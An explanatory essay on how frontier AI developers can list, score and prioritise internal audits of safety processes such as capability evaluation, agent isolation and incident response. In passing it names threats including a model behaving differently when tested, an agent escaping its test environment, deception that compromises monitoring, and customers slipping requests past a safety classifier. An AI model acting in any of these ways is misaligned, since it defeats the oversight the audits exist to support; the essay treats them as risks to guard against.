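# How frontier AI developers should schedule and prioritise audits of their safety processes

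## What an audit of a safety process is

An audit of a safety process is an independent, evidence-based check of whether the process is well designed and works in practice. The companies that build the most capable AI systems run many safety processes. They test models for dangerous capabilities, contain AI agents during experiments, guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, respond to incidents, and decide when a model is fit for release. They have too few auditors to check every process at once, so someone has to decide which to audit first and how long the others can wait.

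### Developers, frameworks and processes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify, but a firm that only builds a product on one of their models does not.

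Many developers have published a safety framework, a document stating how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. These risks are usually help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control over an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published such a document as of May 2025.

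A safety framework is a set of promises, and a safety process is a repeated activity or control that carries them out. Suppose a developer promises to contain serious incidents quickly. The process behind that promise is incident response, which consists of an engineer on call, rules about whom to wake, the technical means of cutting off a model, and a written plan that ties these together. The plan names the person who may shut a model down and lists whom to notify if someone steals the weights, but nobody at the company has ever rehearsed it.

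### Auditing a process and evaluating a model

An evaluation, as most people in AI use the word, measures a property of a model, such as whether it can find software vulnerabilities or whether it tends to deceive its users. Specialist organisations like METR and Apollo Research do this work for developers. An evaluation might establish that the invented developer's newest model can write working attack code, but not whether staff would notice a customer using it to do so, or whether the on-call engineer could cut that customer off at three in the morning.

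Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a company by one of its parts. They describe several ways to make it. Auditors may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere in the company. The developer may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test, so that the deployed system differs from the one tested. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe in combination. A company may also protect its public interface well but leave its stored model weights exposed, which would let a thief take the model without any of the safeguards.

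Evaluating models is also a safety process, so someone can audit it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives several reasons why a developer's own evaluations might mislead. The developer may never test for a certain capability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people running the tests often built the model and want to ship it. A sufficiently capable model might also behave differently when tested. An auditor would therefore look at how the team chooses its tests and sit in on its discussions of worrying results.

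The opposite mistake is to audit committees and policies without examining the systems that are supposed to carry those policies out. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that it had failed to patch. The paper divides audits into model, system and governance levels, and places incident response at the system level, alongside access controls, logging and the protection of weights.

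### What the auditor is trying to establish

Whether the invented developer's incident response is "fine" depends on what one is asking.

An audit can check compliance, meaning whether the company does what its framework promises. If the framework promises only "a documented incident-response plan", the developer complies as long as the document exists. Adequacy is the separate question of whether that plan, carried out as written, would keep the damage from a stolen model or an escaped agent to an acceptable level. Homewood and colleagues cover only compliance and leave adequacy to other work. They acknowledge that loosely worded commitments are still a problem, because almost any conduct can satisfy a vague enough promise, and the review then becomes box-ticking.

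The proposed remedy is to break each promise into controls, which are specific measures whose presence an outsider can check. In the sample provided, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. Its controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, and a quarterly review of threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective. This is more work for the company than grading the framework as it stands, and rigid controls can be slow to adapt when a new risk appears.

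Auditors also separate design from operation. A control is well designed if it would work when followed, and it operates effectively if people do follow it and it works. A reviewer can judge much of the design by reading the plan, for example whether it covers theft of model weights and whether anyone has the authority to act at a weekend. To assess operation, which cannot be established by reading, Homewood and colleagues look to staff interviews, walkthroughs in which the reviewer traces a piece of work from start to finish, and live tests such as an incident-response run-through.

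The invented developer has held no rehearsals. If it has also had no serious incidents, there is no evidence yet of how its incident response works in practice, so the audit should report it as "untested", not "working". The sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues lists incident response as an untested capability with high residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls are counted. An audit could also find a more ordinary problem, as in their sample finding, where the company's normal retention rules had deleted conversation logs that investigators would need, before anyone had opened an investigation.

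An audit that reviews only documents can miss whether staff follow them. Boeing had written procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits of its actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

### How sure the auditor can be

The auditor also has to tell readers how far they can rely on the report. Reasonable assurance means that the auditor has enough appropriate evidence to state a conclusion with confidence, though never with certainty. Limited assurance rests on fewer procedures or narrower access and supports a weaker conclusion. For the unrehearsed plan, a limited-assurance report might say, "We reviewed the plan and interviewed its owner, and found no obvious gap." To give reasonable assurance that the company can contain an incident, the auditor would need to see records of real incidents or observe an exercise. Gomez and colleagues hold that if the company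 refuses that access, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

Brundage and colleagues stretch this two-step scale into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for external audits.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
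| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to those who designed the checks |

The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to its cost estimates, which are for audits of whole systems or companies, so auditing a single process should cost less. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments and may benefit from its call for more of them.

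The word "audit" is contested. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for their proposal, because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

### Who does the checking

Most listed companies divide risk management among separate groups so that nobody makes the final judgement on their own work. They use the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the internal audit profession's global association.

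The operating team is the first line. At the invented developer, these are the engineers who would respond to an incident, and they are responsible for both the risk and the plan. The risk team is the second line. It helps, monitors and challenges the engineers, and should already have noticed that nobody has rehearsed the plan. Internal audit is the third line. It takes no part in daily operations, stays independent of senior management, and reports to the board of directors, typically through an audit committee. It would examine the engineers' plan and ask why the risk team had not dealt with the lack of a rehearsal.

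The head of internal audit is usually called the chief audit executive. Schuett distinguishes this role from that of the chief risk officer, the senior manager responsible for risk, who tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that account. Board members need this assessment because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may be tempted to tell them what they want to hear.

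External assessors come from outside the company. Homewood and colleagues compared several types and found that none had every skill needed. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know compliance work and can handle confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models deeply but have no record of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two. Their ratings are their own judgements and aren't based on any trial of the different assessors.

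A company can also outsource some or all of its internal audit. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of it in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who hires outside specialists for particular audits. That way the company can keep its most sensitive material, such as model weights, within a small internal group.

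The IIA also publishes the profession's rules, the Global Internal Audit Standards (2024 edition). Standard 9.5, which Schuett quotes, requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. If an outside security firm has just tested the developer's shutdown mechanism, internal audit does not need to test it again. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Standards also require the audit plan to be based on a risk assessment done at least once a year, but set no fixed interval for auditing any particular area.

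### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett argues that every frontier developer should have an internal audit function. As of 2024, he could find no public information that any of them had one. He expects the function to identify safety practices that do not work, including superficial compliance with a framework that promises very expensive pauses in development. It would also give the board a source of information that management does not control, and give employees a trusted contact if, for example, they think a model is showing dangerous tendencies but their manager wants to release it anyway.

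To illustrate the board's need, he cites OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. He adds that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed there. Evidence from other industries is only suggestive. Studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to set up an audit function. Nobody had yet studied internal audit at a frontier developer.

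Schuett acknowledges that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and perhaps for the company, though executives racing competitors may disagree. Senior managers can also gain informal control over internal auditors, regardless of formal reporting lines, which is his main reason for wanting external assessors as well. Internal audit also depends on auditors who are able and willing to find what is wrong, and few candidates know both auditing and AI.

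He thinks none of this defeats the case, and that seems right. But he does not say what the auditors would do from day to day, and the shortage of qualified people makes that question pressing. He also doubts that voluntary adoption will be enough, and some laws and codes have since begun to require assurance.

### Why timing is a problem

Audit findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Outside threats change too. Gomez and colleagues recount that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans still closely directed its model, and that in November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that used the model far more autonomously.

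Audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways round its safeguards. Findings about who may approve a release can stay accurate for much longer. Brundage and colleagues count incident response among the parts of a company that change more slowly, and suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year, with extra checks after a major event.

Auditors are scarce and each audit takes substantial work, so developers cannot simply audit everything more often. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues budgets 100 days for auditing the cyber evaluations, 100 for the filters that block harmful outputs and 80 for incident response. If those are person-days, these three audits alone would take more than one auditor's working year.

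Hiring would not remove the constraint either, because audits also take up the time of the people being audited, who sit for interviews, find records, walk the auditor through the system, and later report on repairs. The engineers who would answer questions about incident response are the same ones who would have to deal with an incident, so past some point more auditing makes the company less safe. Gomez and colleagues treat this load on safety staff as a limit on audit frequency in its own right.

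Planning frequency is how often the chief audit executive revises the risk scores and the plan. The audit interval is the time between two audits of the same process. Suppose the invented developer's board approves a plan in January that schedules the incident-response audit for the third quarter. In March the company gives its own staff access to a much more capable agent. At the next quarterly revision, the chief audit executive moves the incident-response audit forward to the second quarter and postpones something less urgent. This changes the plan without adding any audits that year. Revising a plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time, whereas shortening the audit interval takes weeks of both the auditors' and the safety staff's time.

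## Listing the processes that can be audited

The chief audit executive needs a list of everything the team could audit before deciding which audits come first. Auditors call this list the audit universe. Each item on it is an auditable unit, meaning one process, system or decision that an auditor can examine on its own.

Professional standards do not require a list of auditable processes. Bruce, in *Internal Audit*, a guide for the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, explains that a company with mature risk management can plan its audits directly from its own company-wide risk assessment. Auditors are more likely to build a separate list where risk management is less mature. This is the case in frontier AI, where Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the use of established risk-management methods is still limited. A list also lets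 the chief audit executive tell the board which high-risk units the team has audited this year and which it has never audited.

### From a harm to its controls

Gomez and colleagues build the list by working backwards from a severe harm. In their example, outsiders use a model's hacking ability to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditor maps the pathways by which that could happen, divides each pathway into steps, and marks where a control could interrupt it. Each of these controls is a candidate for the list.

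The invented developer's newest model can write working attack code. On the most obvious pathway, the developer releases the model, and a customer words a request so that it gets past the safety classifier (the filter that blocks harmful outputs). The customer then attacks a power company and keeps going because nobody cuts off the account. Five controls could stop this. Capability evaluation should reveal the hacking ability before release, and the people who decide on the release should take it into account. The classifier should block the request. If it fails, someone should notice the pattern of misuse, and incident response should end it. These controls match the sample units that Gomez and colleagues list.

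Other pathways to the same harm involve other controls. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot run classifiers or monitor use. The only controls are then the limits on who can access the weights and the response once someone notices the theft. An employee might misuse a model months before anyone decides whether to release it, so the developer has to monitor its own staff's use. An AI agent might break out of a test environment and attack an outside system. Isolation is the main control against this, backed by internal monitoring and incident response.

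The auditor then repeats the exercise for other harms. Gomez and colleagues' sample risk register also includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights by a state, internal misuse of an unreleased model, and an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability. Some of these are also pathways to a cyberattack, and the auditor can file them under either heading as long as their controls end up on the list. Many controls apply to more than one harm, so the list grows slowly after the first few harms.

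Ziosi and colleagues survey methods that safety engineers use for this kind of tracing. In a hazard and operability study, a group takes each feature of a design and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more" or "less" of it. For the isolation of agents, considering "more network access than intended" might lead the group to a forgotten internet connection, and considering "less logging" might lead it to an escape that nobody could reconstruct afterwards. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts ask how each component of a system could fail. A fishbone diagram traces a bad event back to its possible causes, which suits a list built from harms, but it works poorly for causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between companies.

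Engineers developed many of these methods for bounded, predictable systems. A general-purpose model is neither bounded nor predictable, so the auditor should expect to miss some pathways. Published catalogues of AI risks can fill some of the gaps, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a catalogue may seem more complete than it is. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity.

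### Checking the list against the framework

In the second step, the auditor works in the opposite direction, listing every commitment in the safety framework and matching each one to at least one unit. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* includes a worksheet that links a company's objectives to categories in its audit universe, and the same layout works for safety commitments.

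Suppose the invented developer has promised in its framework that employees can raise safety concerns without retaliation. A staff channel helps the company learn that some other control has failed, but it does not block any particular attack, so none of the pathways above led to this promise. The reverse check therefore adds a unit for it. The developer has also promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capability levels, and no unit covers that either. The evaluation team is the natural owner, so the auditor adds forecasting to the scope of the capability-evaluation unit.

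The framework alone would not be a sufficient source. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and cover less systematically how people deploy them and what tools and access the models have. An auditor who worked only from a framework would produce a list with the same gaps. At the invented developer, for example, the framework does not mention monitoring of internal model use, which was added to the list from the pathways. The auditor should keep that unit and tell the board that the framework omits it.

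Neither check will find a team that the auditors have never heard of. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement*, guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, suggests comparing the list with the general ledger, organisation charts, major operating systems and the process for approving new products. An AI developer would do well to add its bill for computing power, because experiments that are missing from an organisation chart still have to be paid for. *Audit Plan*, a guide from the consultancy Gartner, recommends a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each risk. An empty column shows a risk that no unit addresses.

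### The invented developer's eight units

These steps give the invented developer the following list. An auditor-day is one auditor's work for one day.

| Auditable unit | Level | Auditor-days per audit | Desired interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Model | 100 | 6 |
| Safety-classifier testing | Model | 100 | 12 |
| Isolation of agents under test | System | 80 | 6 |
| Model-weight access | System | 80 | 12 |
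| Monitoring of internal model use | System | 80 | 12 |
| Incident response | System | 80 | 24 |
| Release decisions | Governance | 40 | 12 |
| Staff channel for safety concerns | Governance | 40 | 24 |

All of these figures are illustrative. The days for capability evaluation, classifier testing and incident response follow the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, and the rest are invented. The desired interval between one audit and the next depends on each unit's risk score. It does not determine how soon the first audit should take place, which matters for an incident-response plan that nobody has rehearsed.

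### Model, system and governance

The levels in the table come from Gomez and colleagues, who rate each level on cost, how much it interferes with the company's releases, and how quickly audit findings become outdated.

| Level | Cost | Friction | How fast findings age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | Fast |
| System | Medium | Medium | At a medium pace |
| Governance | Low | Low | Slowly |
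| All three together | High | Medium | Slowly |

Model-level audits check whether tests reveal what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack. They need scarce specialists, secure access to the model and repeated testing, and they can delay a release. System-level audits examine the systems around the model, which change mostly when engineers decide to change them. Ordinary IT and security auditors already know much of the method. In governance-level audits, auditors use interviews, documents and walkthroughs to find out who may decide what.

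The ratings are qualitative judgements, and some are worth reconsidering. Many developers already let outside evaluators into their release process, which lowers the extra cost of a model-level audit, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. They rate the combined audit well for ageing because one layer can catch or compensate for decay in another. That seems generous, since the model-level findings in a combined audit become outdated just as quickly as they would alone.

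Audits at each level miss some problems, so a chief audit executive who is short of auditor-days has reason not to fill the plan with governance audits, even though these take less time and stay valid for longer. A governance audit can miss technical failures like the one at Equifax. The board can learn from a system-level audit whether staff would catch a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Model-level audits don't protect against theft of the weights, and may not be feasible for an unreleased model that changes every few days. The developer has to rely on isolation and internal monitoring for such a model, which is a good reason to make each of those a separate audit unit.

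### Making a promise testable

An auditor who maps commitments to units will soon find some that nobody could test. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". They also cite Anthropic's statement that it "may" ask outside experts for input before making certain final decisions, which holds whether or not Anthropic asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest rewriting such clauses as if-then commitments, so that the company names the condition under which it must consult experts.

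Until a company does so, the reviewer can grade the framework as it stands. This takes little effort, and outsiders can easily follow the result because each grade corresponds to a sentence they can read. However, two reviewers may grade the same sentence differently.

The second option is to break each commitment into controls. For the invented developer's promise to contain serious incidents quickly, the auditor and the response team might agree on these:

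- The engineer on call can cut off any model within 30 minutes, at any hour.
- The company rehearses its response plan twice a year.
- Staff keep the logs of any flagged session for at least 90 days.

Each control has a yes-or-no answer. The developer has never held a rehearsal, so it would fail the second control, even though it could claim to satisfy the original sentence.

Some processes can't be audited usefully with a yes-or-no question. Nearly every developer evaluates its models somehow, for example, so it is more useful to ask how well it does so. For these processes, Homewood and colleagues describe a five-level maturity scale, which they illustrate with forecasts of dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2, it has a written process and repeats it, perhaps every quarter. At level 3, it carries out the process consistently, and managers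 fully use the forecasts in decisions about preparedness. At level 4, it measures how accurate its forecasts were and updates them when new information arrives. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores. The company sets a target level for each process, often level 3, and complies if it reaches that level.

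Maturity scales take a lot of work to write, and organisations seldom use them to judge compliance. They can also lead organisations to keep improving a process when a single repair would do. It makes sense for the invented developer to use controls for incident response and weight access, and to reserve the maturity scale for capability evaluation and perhaps the staff channel.

Under both methods, a company that simply describes what it already does will pass. Homewood and colleagues, for example, would let the company draw up the controls before the review, starting with those already in place. Internal audit should therefore check the controls against the pathway they are meant to block, and ask whether they would have stopped the thief or the customer.

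### How large a unit should be

Bruce calls dividing processes into units an art. If there are too many units, auditors spend their time updating the background information and risk assessment for each one, but assessments of a few broad units lack the detail that would show auditors where to look.

If the invented developer treated security as a single unit, covering weight access, the isolation of agents and monitoring of internal use, an auditor might find tight control over the weights and good monitoring, rate the whole unit satisfactory, and mention only in an appendix that one test environment has an open connection to the internet. If the developer instead split incident response into four units (the on-call rota, the shutdown mechanism, log retention and the list of people to notify), the audit team would maintain four risk scores, hold four opening meetings and interview the same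 engineers four times. The team still might not learn whether the response works as a whole, because no single audit would follow an incident from the first alert to the shutdown.

The right size for a unit also depends on the kind of audits the team does. *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work*, from the Chartered IIA, the professional body for the UK and Ireland, advises fewer units for a team that prefers broad audits and more for one that does short, focused audits. For a frontier developer, a sensible test is whether one manager owns the unit, one team could audit it in a single engagement, and its parts change at about the same speed. "Security" doesn't meet the last condition, because a test environment may change weekly and the rules on weight access perhaps once a year.

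Whoever runs the list also needs rules for changing it. Bruce wants an approval process for adding, merging or deleting units. Deletion deserves the most care, because a process that drops off the list will not get a risk score, and nobody will notice that it isn't being audited. The Chartered IIA advises reviewing the list at least once a year and after any material change, such as a new product.

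### Shared controls, contractors and missing processes

Incident response appeared on three of the four pathways to the cyberattack: the customer's, the thief's and the escaped agent's. The auditor could examine it separately for each pathway, which would give a fuller picture of that pathway but repeat much of the work. Bruce describes the same choice at ordinary companies, where a central finance team may run controls for every line of business, and he leaves the answer to judgement. For incident response, treating it as a single unit to audit is better, because the same engineers and plan would deal with all three pathways. The list should record every pathway the unit serves, so that whoever assesses its risk can see how much depends on it.

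A fault can recur across units even when they share no control. Deleting logs too soon, for example, hampers incident response, the monitoring of staff and any investigation into an agent's escape. Three auditors covering these areas separately might each report it as a minor problem. The Federal Reserve expects bank auditors to look for such patterns, judge their combined effect and report them to senior management and the audit committee.

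Contractors may run some of the processes on the list. The invented developer might pay an outside firm to run its biological-weapons tests and store its model weights with a cloud provider. Under the Chartered IIA's guidance, auditors should consider a control that a third party operates in as much detail as an internal one. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But the developer's auditors can inspect a contractor only if the contract allows it, and the IIA suggests including critical third parties where the company has such audit rights. Without those rights, the auditors can still examine how the developer chose the firm and how it checks the firm's work. They should keep the process on the list, mark what they could not inspect, and press for audit rights when the contract is due for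 renewal.

Processes that should exist but do not are the hardest to find. They have no budget or manager, so comparing the list with the ledger or the organisation chart will not reveal them, but tracing pathways can. On the customer's pathway, for example, someone was supposed to notice a pattern of misuse, yet the table has no unit for this. The invented developer filters single outputs and monitors its own staff, but nobody looks for suspicious patterns across customer accounts.

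An auditor can establish that a process is missing in less than 80 days and report the gap to the board at once. The process becomes a ninth unit once someone has built it. The Federal Reserve tells bank auditors to challenge management when controls are missing, and allows them to recommend restricting the business concerned until effective controls are in place. For the invented developer, that could mean withholding the model's strongest hacking abilities from most customers until a team is monitoring for misuse.

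## Scoring processes for risk

The hypothetical developer has eight units on its list and a ninth still to build. The chief audit executive gives each unit a risk score to decide which to audit first. Calculating the scores is easy, but it is harder to get honest inputs and to know whether auditing a high-scoring unit would do much good.

### Common formulas

The basic formula multiplies two ratings:

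risk score = likelihood × impact

An assessor typically rates each from 1 to 5, so scores run from 1 to 25. In their sample risk register, Gomez and colleagues score three harms at 15: the catastrophic cyberattack, theft of the weights by a state, and help with mass-casualty weapons. A missed dangerous capability gets 10, and internal misuse gets 8.

The assessor first needs to decide whose losses count as impact. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the definitions of risk in two international standards. ISO 31000, which covers all of an organisation's activities, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Safety audits need the Guide 51 definition, because under ISO 31000 a company might give a leak of its product plans the same impact score of 5 as an attack on a hospital.

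Likelihood and impact can describe the world with or without the company's controls. Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and the assessor then reduces it by the strength of the controls, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect):

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control strength)

Suppose the risk team rates theft of the weights at 4 × 5 = 20, and the security team says its access controls are 80% effective. Residual risk is then 20 × 0.2 = 4, and weight access drops towards the bottom of the list. But the audit is supposed to establish how effective those controls are. If the auditor accepts the security team's figure, the processes whose owners are most confident will never get an audit. Gomez and colleagues use the ratings from earlier audits to estimate residual risk, which is sounder. Where nobody independent has tested a control, the auditor should assume it has little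 effect. If the access controls are assumed to be 20% effective, weight access scores 20 × 0.8 = 16.

Many audit teams also want the score to reflect how long a process has gone unexamined and how much has changed since. A weighted sum can include both. The assessor scores every factor on the same scale, here 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. In this invented example, the auditors have recently examined capability evaluation but have never examined incident response.

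| Factor | Weight | Incident response | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Time since last audit | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Past findings | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| Staff turnover | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rate of change | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **5.7** | **6.4** |

Capability evaluation ranks first under the original weights. If the chief audit executive cuts the weight on rate of change to 0.1 and raises the weight on time since last audit to 0.3, incident response leads by 6.5 to 5.7. Both sets of weights look reasonable, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

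Adding the scores also lets minor factors outweigh the main one. With the weights in the table, a process with no residual risk could score 6 because it is new to the auditors, short of staff and always changing, while a process with the maximum residual risk and zeros elsewhere would score 4. Adding also counts some risk twice, since high turnover matters mainly because it makes a fault more likely, and residual risk should already include that.

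### Who supplies the numbers

Most of the inputs come from people with an interest in the result.

| Input | Usual source | How it could be biased |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The risk team's analysis of possible harms | Managers who want a release play down the worst case; teams that want budget play it up |
| Likelihood | Capability tests, security assessments, records of incidents and near misses | The people who built the model often run the tests |
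| Control strength | The operating team's own assessment; earlier audits | Teams rate their own work generously |
| Time since last audit | Audit records | Auditors count a narrow review as a full audit |
| Past findings | Audit reports | Auditors find faults only where they look; managers bargain over how serious a finding is |
| Staff turnover | Personnel records | Managers leave out contractors and internal transfers |
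| Rate of change | Code and deployment logs | Engineers label large changes as minor |

The auditors also have biases. A team of former security engineers may give security processes high risk scores because it knows how to audit them.

Honest assessors can also disagree because words like "likely" and "severe" are vague. The blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites a finding by Budescu, Broomell and Po that people understand such words very differently even when given guidelines on what they mean. The post also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. When most answers fall on two adjacent numbers, one assessor's change of mind can move a process a long way up or down the ranking.

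It helps to attach a figure to each rating, for example "4 = between 10% and 50% a year", and to have the risk team and the auditors score separately before they compare. A large gap between their scores is worth discussing, because one side may know something the other doesn't.

### When the ratings reverse the order

Many companies plot likelihood and impact on a coloured grid called a risk matrix, with red for the highest risks and green for the lowest. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and showed that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Multiplying the ratings leads to the same error:

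| | Likelihood × impact | Score | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2 × 5 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Risk B | 4 × 3 | 12 | 30% | 20 | 6 |

An auditor who follows the scores will start with B, although A's expected loss is about 17 times as large.

This happens because the ratings are only ranks. A 5 for impact is worse than a 3, but the ratings don't show how much worse. In this example, the loss is 500 times larger but the rating is only two thirds higher. If each step on both scales multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, the assessor could rank the risks correctly by adding their ratings. The ratings would then work as logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Here the steps for impact are much wider than those for likelihood, so adding gives 7 for both risks.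 The reliable fix is to record the estimates themselves, 1% and 10,000, and multiply them.

Cox found that the errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be rarer. In that case a matrix can do worse than a random ordering. He illustrates this with a two-by-two matrix in which both quantities range from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both values are low, so the risk goes in the green cell, and its true size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high, but its true size is only 0.09. When frequency and severity follow this formula, every risk in a medium cell is smaller than every risk in the green cell.

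In frontier AI, more serious events are probably rarer. Users get models to break minor rules every day, and nobody expects a mass-casualty attack every year. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many fields, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious events and so make them rare.

The researchers tested Cox's worry on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. They estimated how common each infection was mostly from records of blood donors, and judged severity themselves in powers of ten. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix did not reverse the order of low and medium risks among the real infections. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and nothing in the low category exceeded 3.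 The researchers had to invent extra infections that fitted the trend in their data to produce a reversal. Two of these were rated medium with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

The more practical problem in their data was poor resolution. Risks in the low category all had the same colour, though they ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Gomez and colleagues' register has the same weakness. Three of its harms are rated 15, so a chief audit executive with time for one audit can't use it to choose among them.

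Redrawing the grid helps only a little. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains Cox's conditions for colouring it. Every risk in a red cell should exceed every risk in a green one, a small increase in risk should not change the colour straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets these conditions, with the top corner red and the whole lowest-likelihood row and lowest-impact column green. The lowest-likelihood row has to be green because its likelihoods run down to zero, so every cell in it contains some negligible risks. Any catastrophe with the lowest likelihood rating is therefore green, however many people it would kill. This is a bad property in a tool for AI developers because their worst harms are all improbable.

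### The case for coarse scores

Matrices are still used despite this criticism, with good reason. They are cheap, and a board member can follow one without training. Julian Talbot (2018) repeats Cox's list of limitations but still considers matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting them afterwards. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that nobody should abandon the method entirely, and that its results should inform a decision but not determine it.

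*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that people prefer them when they have little or no data, which is an AI developer's usual position. An estimate of 1% a year looks precise but may have no better basis than a score of 2 out of 5, and it may impress the board more than it should. However, an explicit estimate is easier to challenge than a score, because an engineer can ask what the 1% is based on or suggest a range instead.

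Coarse scores are good enough to separate the extremes. An auditor can tell without estimating probabilities that agents escaping from a test environment matter more than a late update to a training manual. A company with 300 units could reasonably use a matrix to set aside the bottom half, then write out estimates for the rest. The invented developer has eight units, so it can skip the matrix.

Explicit estimates also help with shared controls, which guard against more than one risk. Incident response, for example, guards against dishonest customers, thieves and escaped agents. If the auditor has an expected loss for each of these three risks, they can add up how much depends on the response team, as long as no loss is counted twice. They cannot do this with ratings from a risk matrix. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns that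 users of a matrix cannot add risks together, so no number of low risks adds up to a medium one.

### Scoring the audit

Every formula so far measures how bad things could get. The chief audit executive is deciding where to send auditors, which calls for an estimate of how much harm an audit would prevent:

expected harm avoided = harm at stake × chance of an undetected fault × chance the audit finds it × chance the company then fixes it

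Harm at stake here means the expected harm from a serious fault if no audit caught it and it stayed in place until someone found it another way. It already includes the chance that an attacker exploits the fault or that the fault leads to an accident.

Of the extra factors in the weighted sum, a long gap since the last audit, high turnover and rapid change raise the chance of an undetected fault, while a history of unrepaired findings lowers the chance of a fix. Because the terms are multiplied together, a process with nothing at stake scores zero, however long ago it was last audited.

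The figures below are invented, with harm in arbitrary units. The last column divides by the auditor-days that each audit takes.

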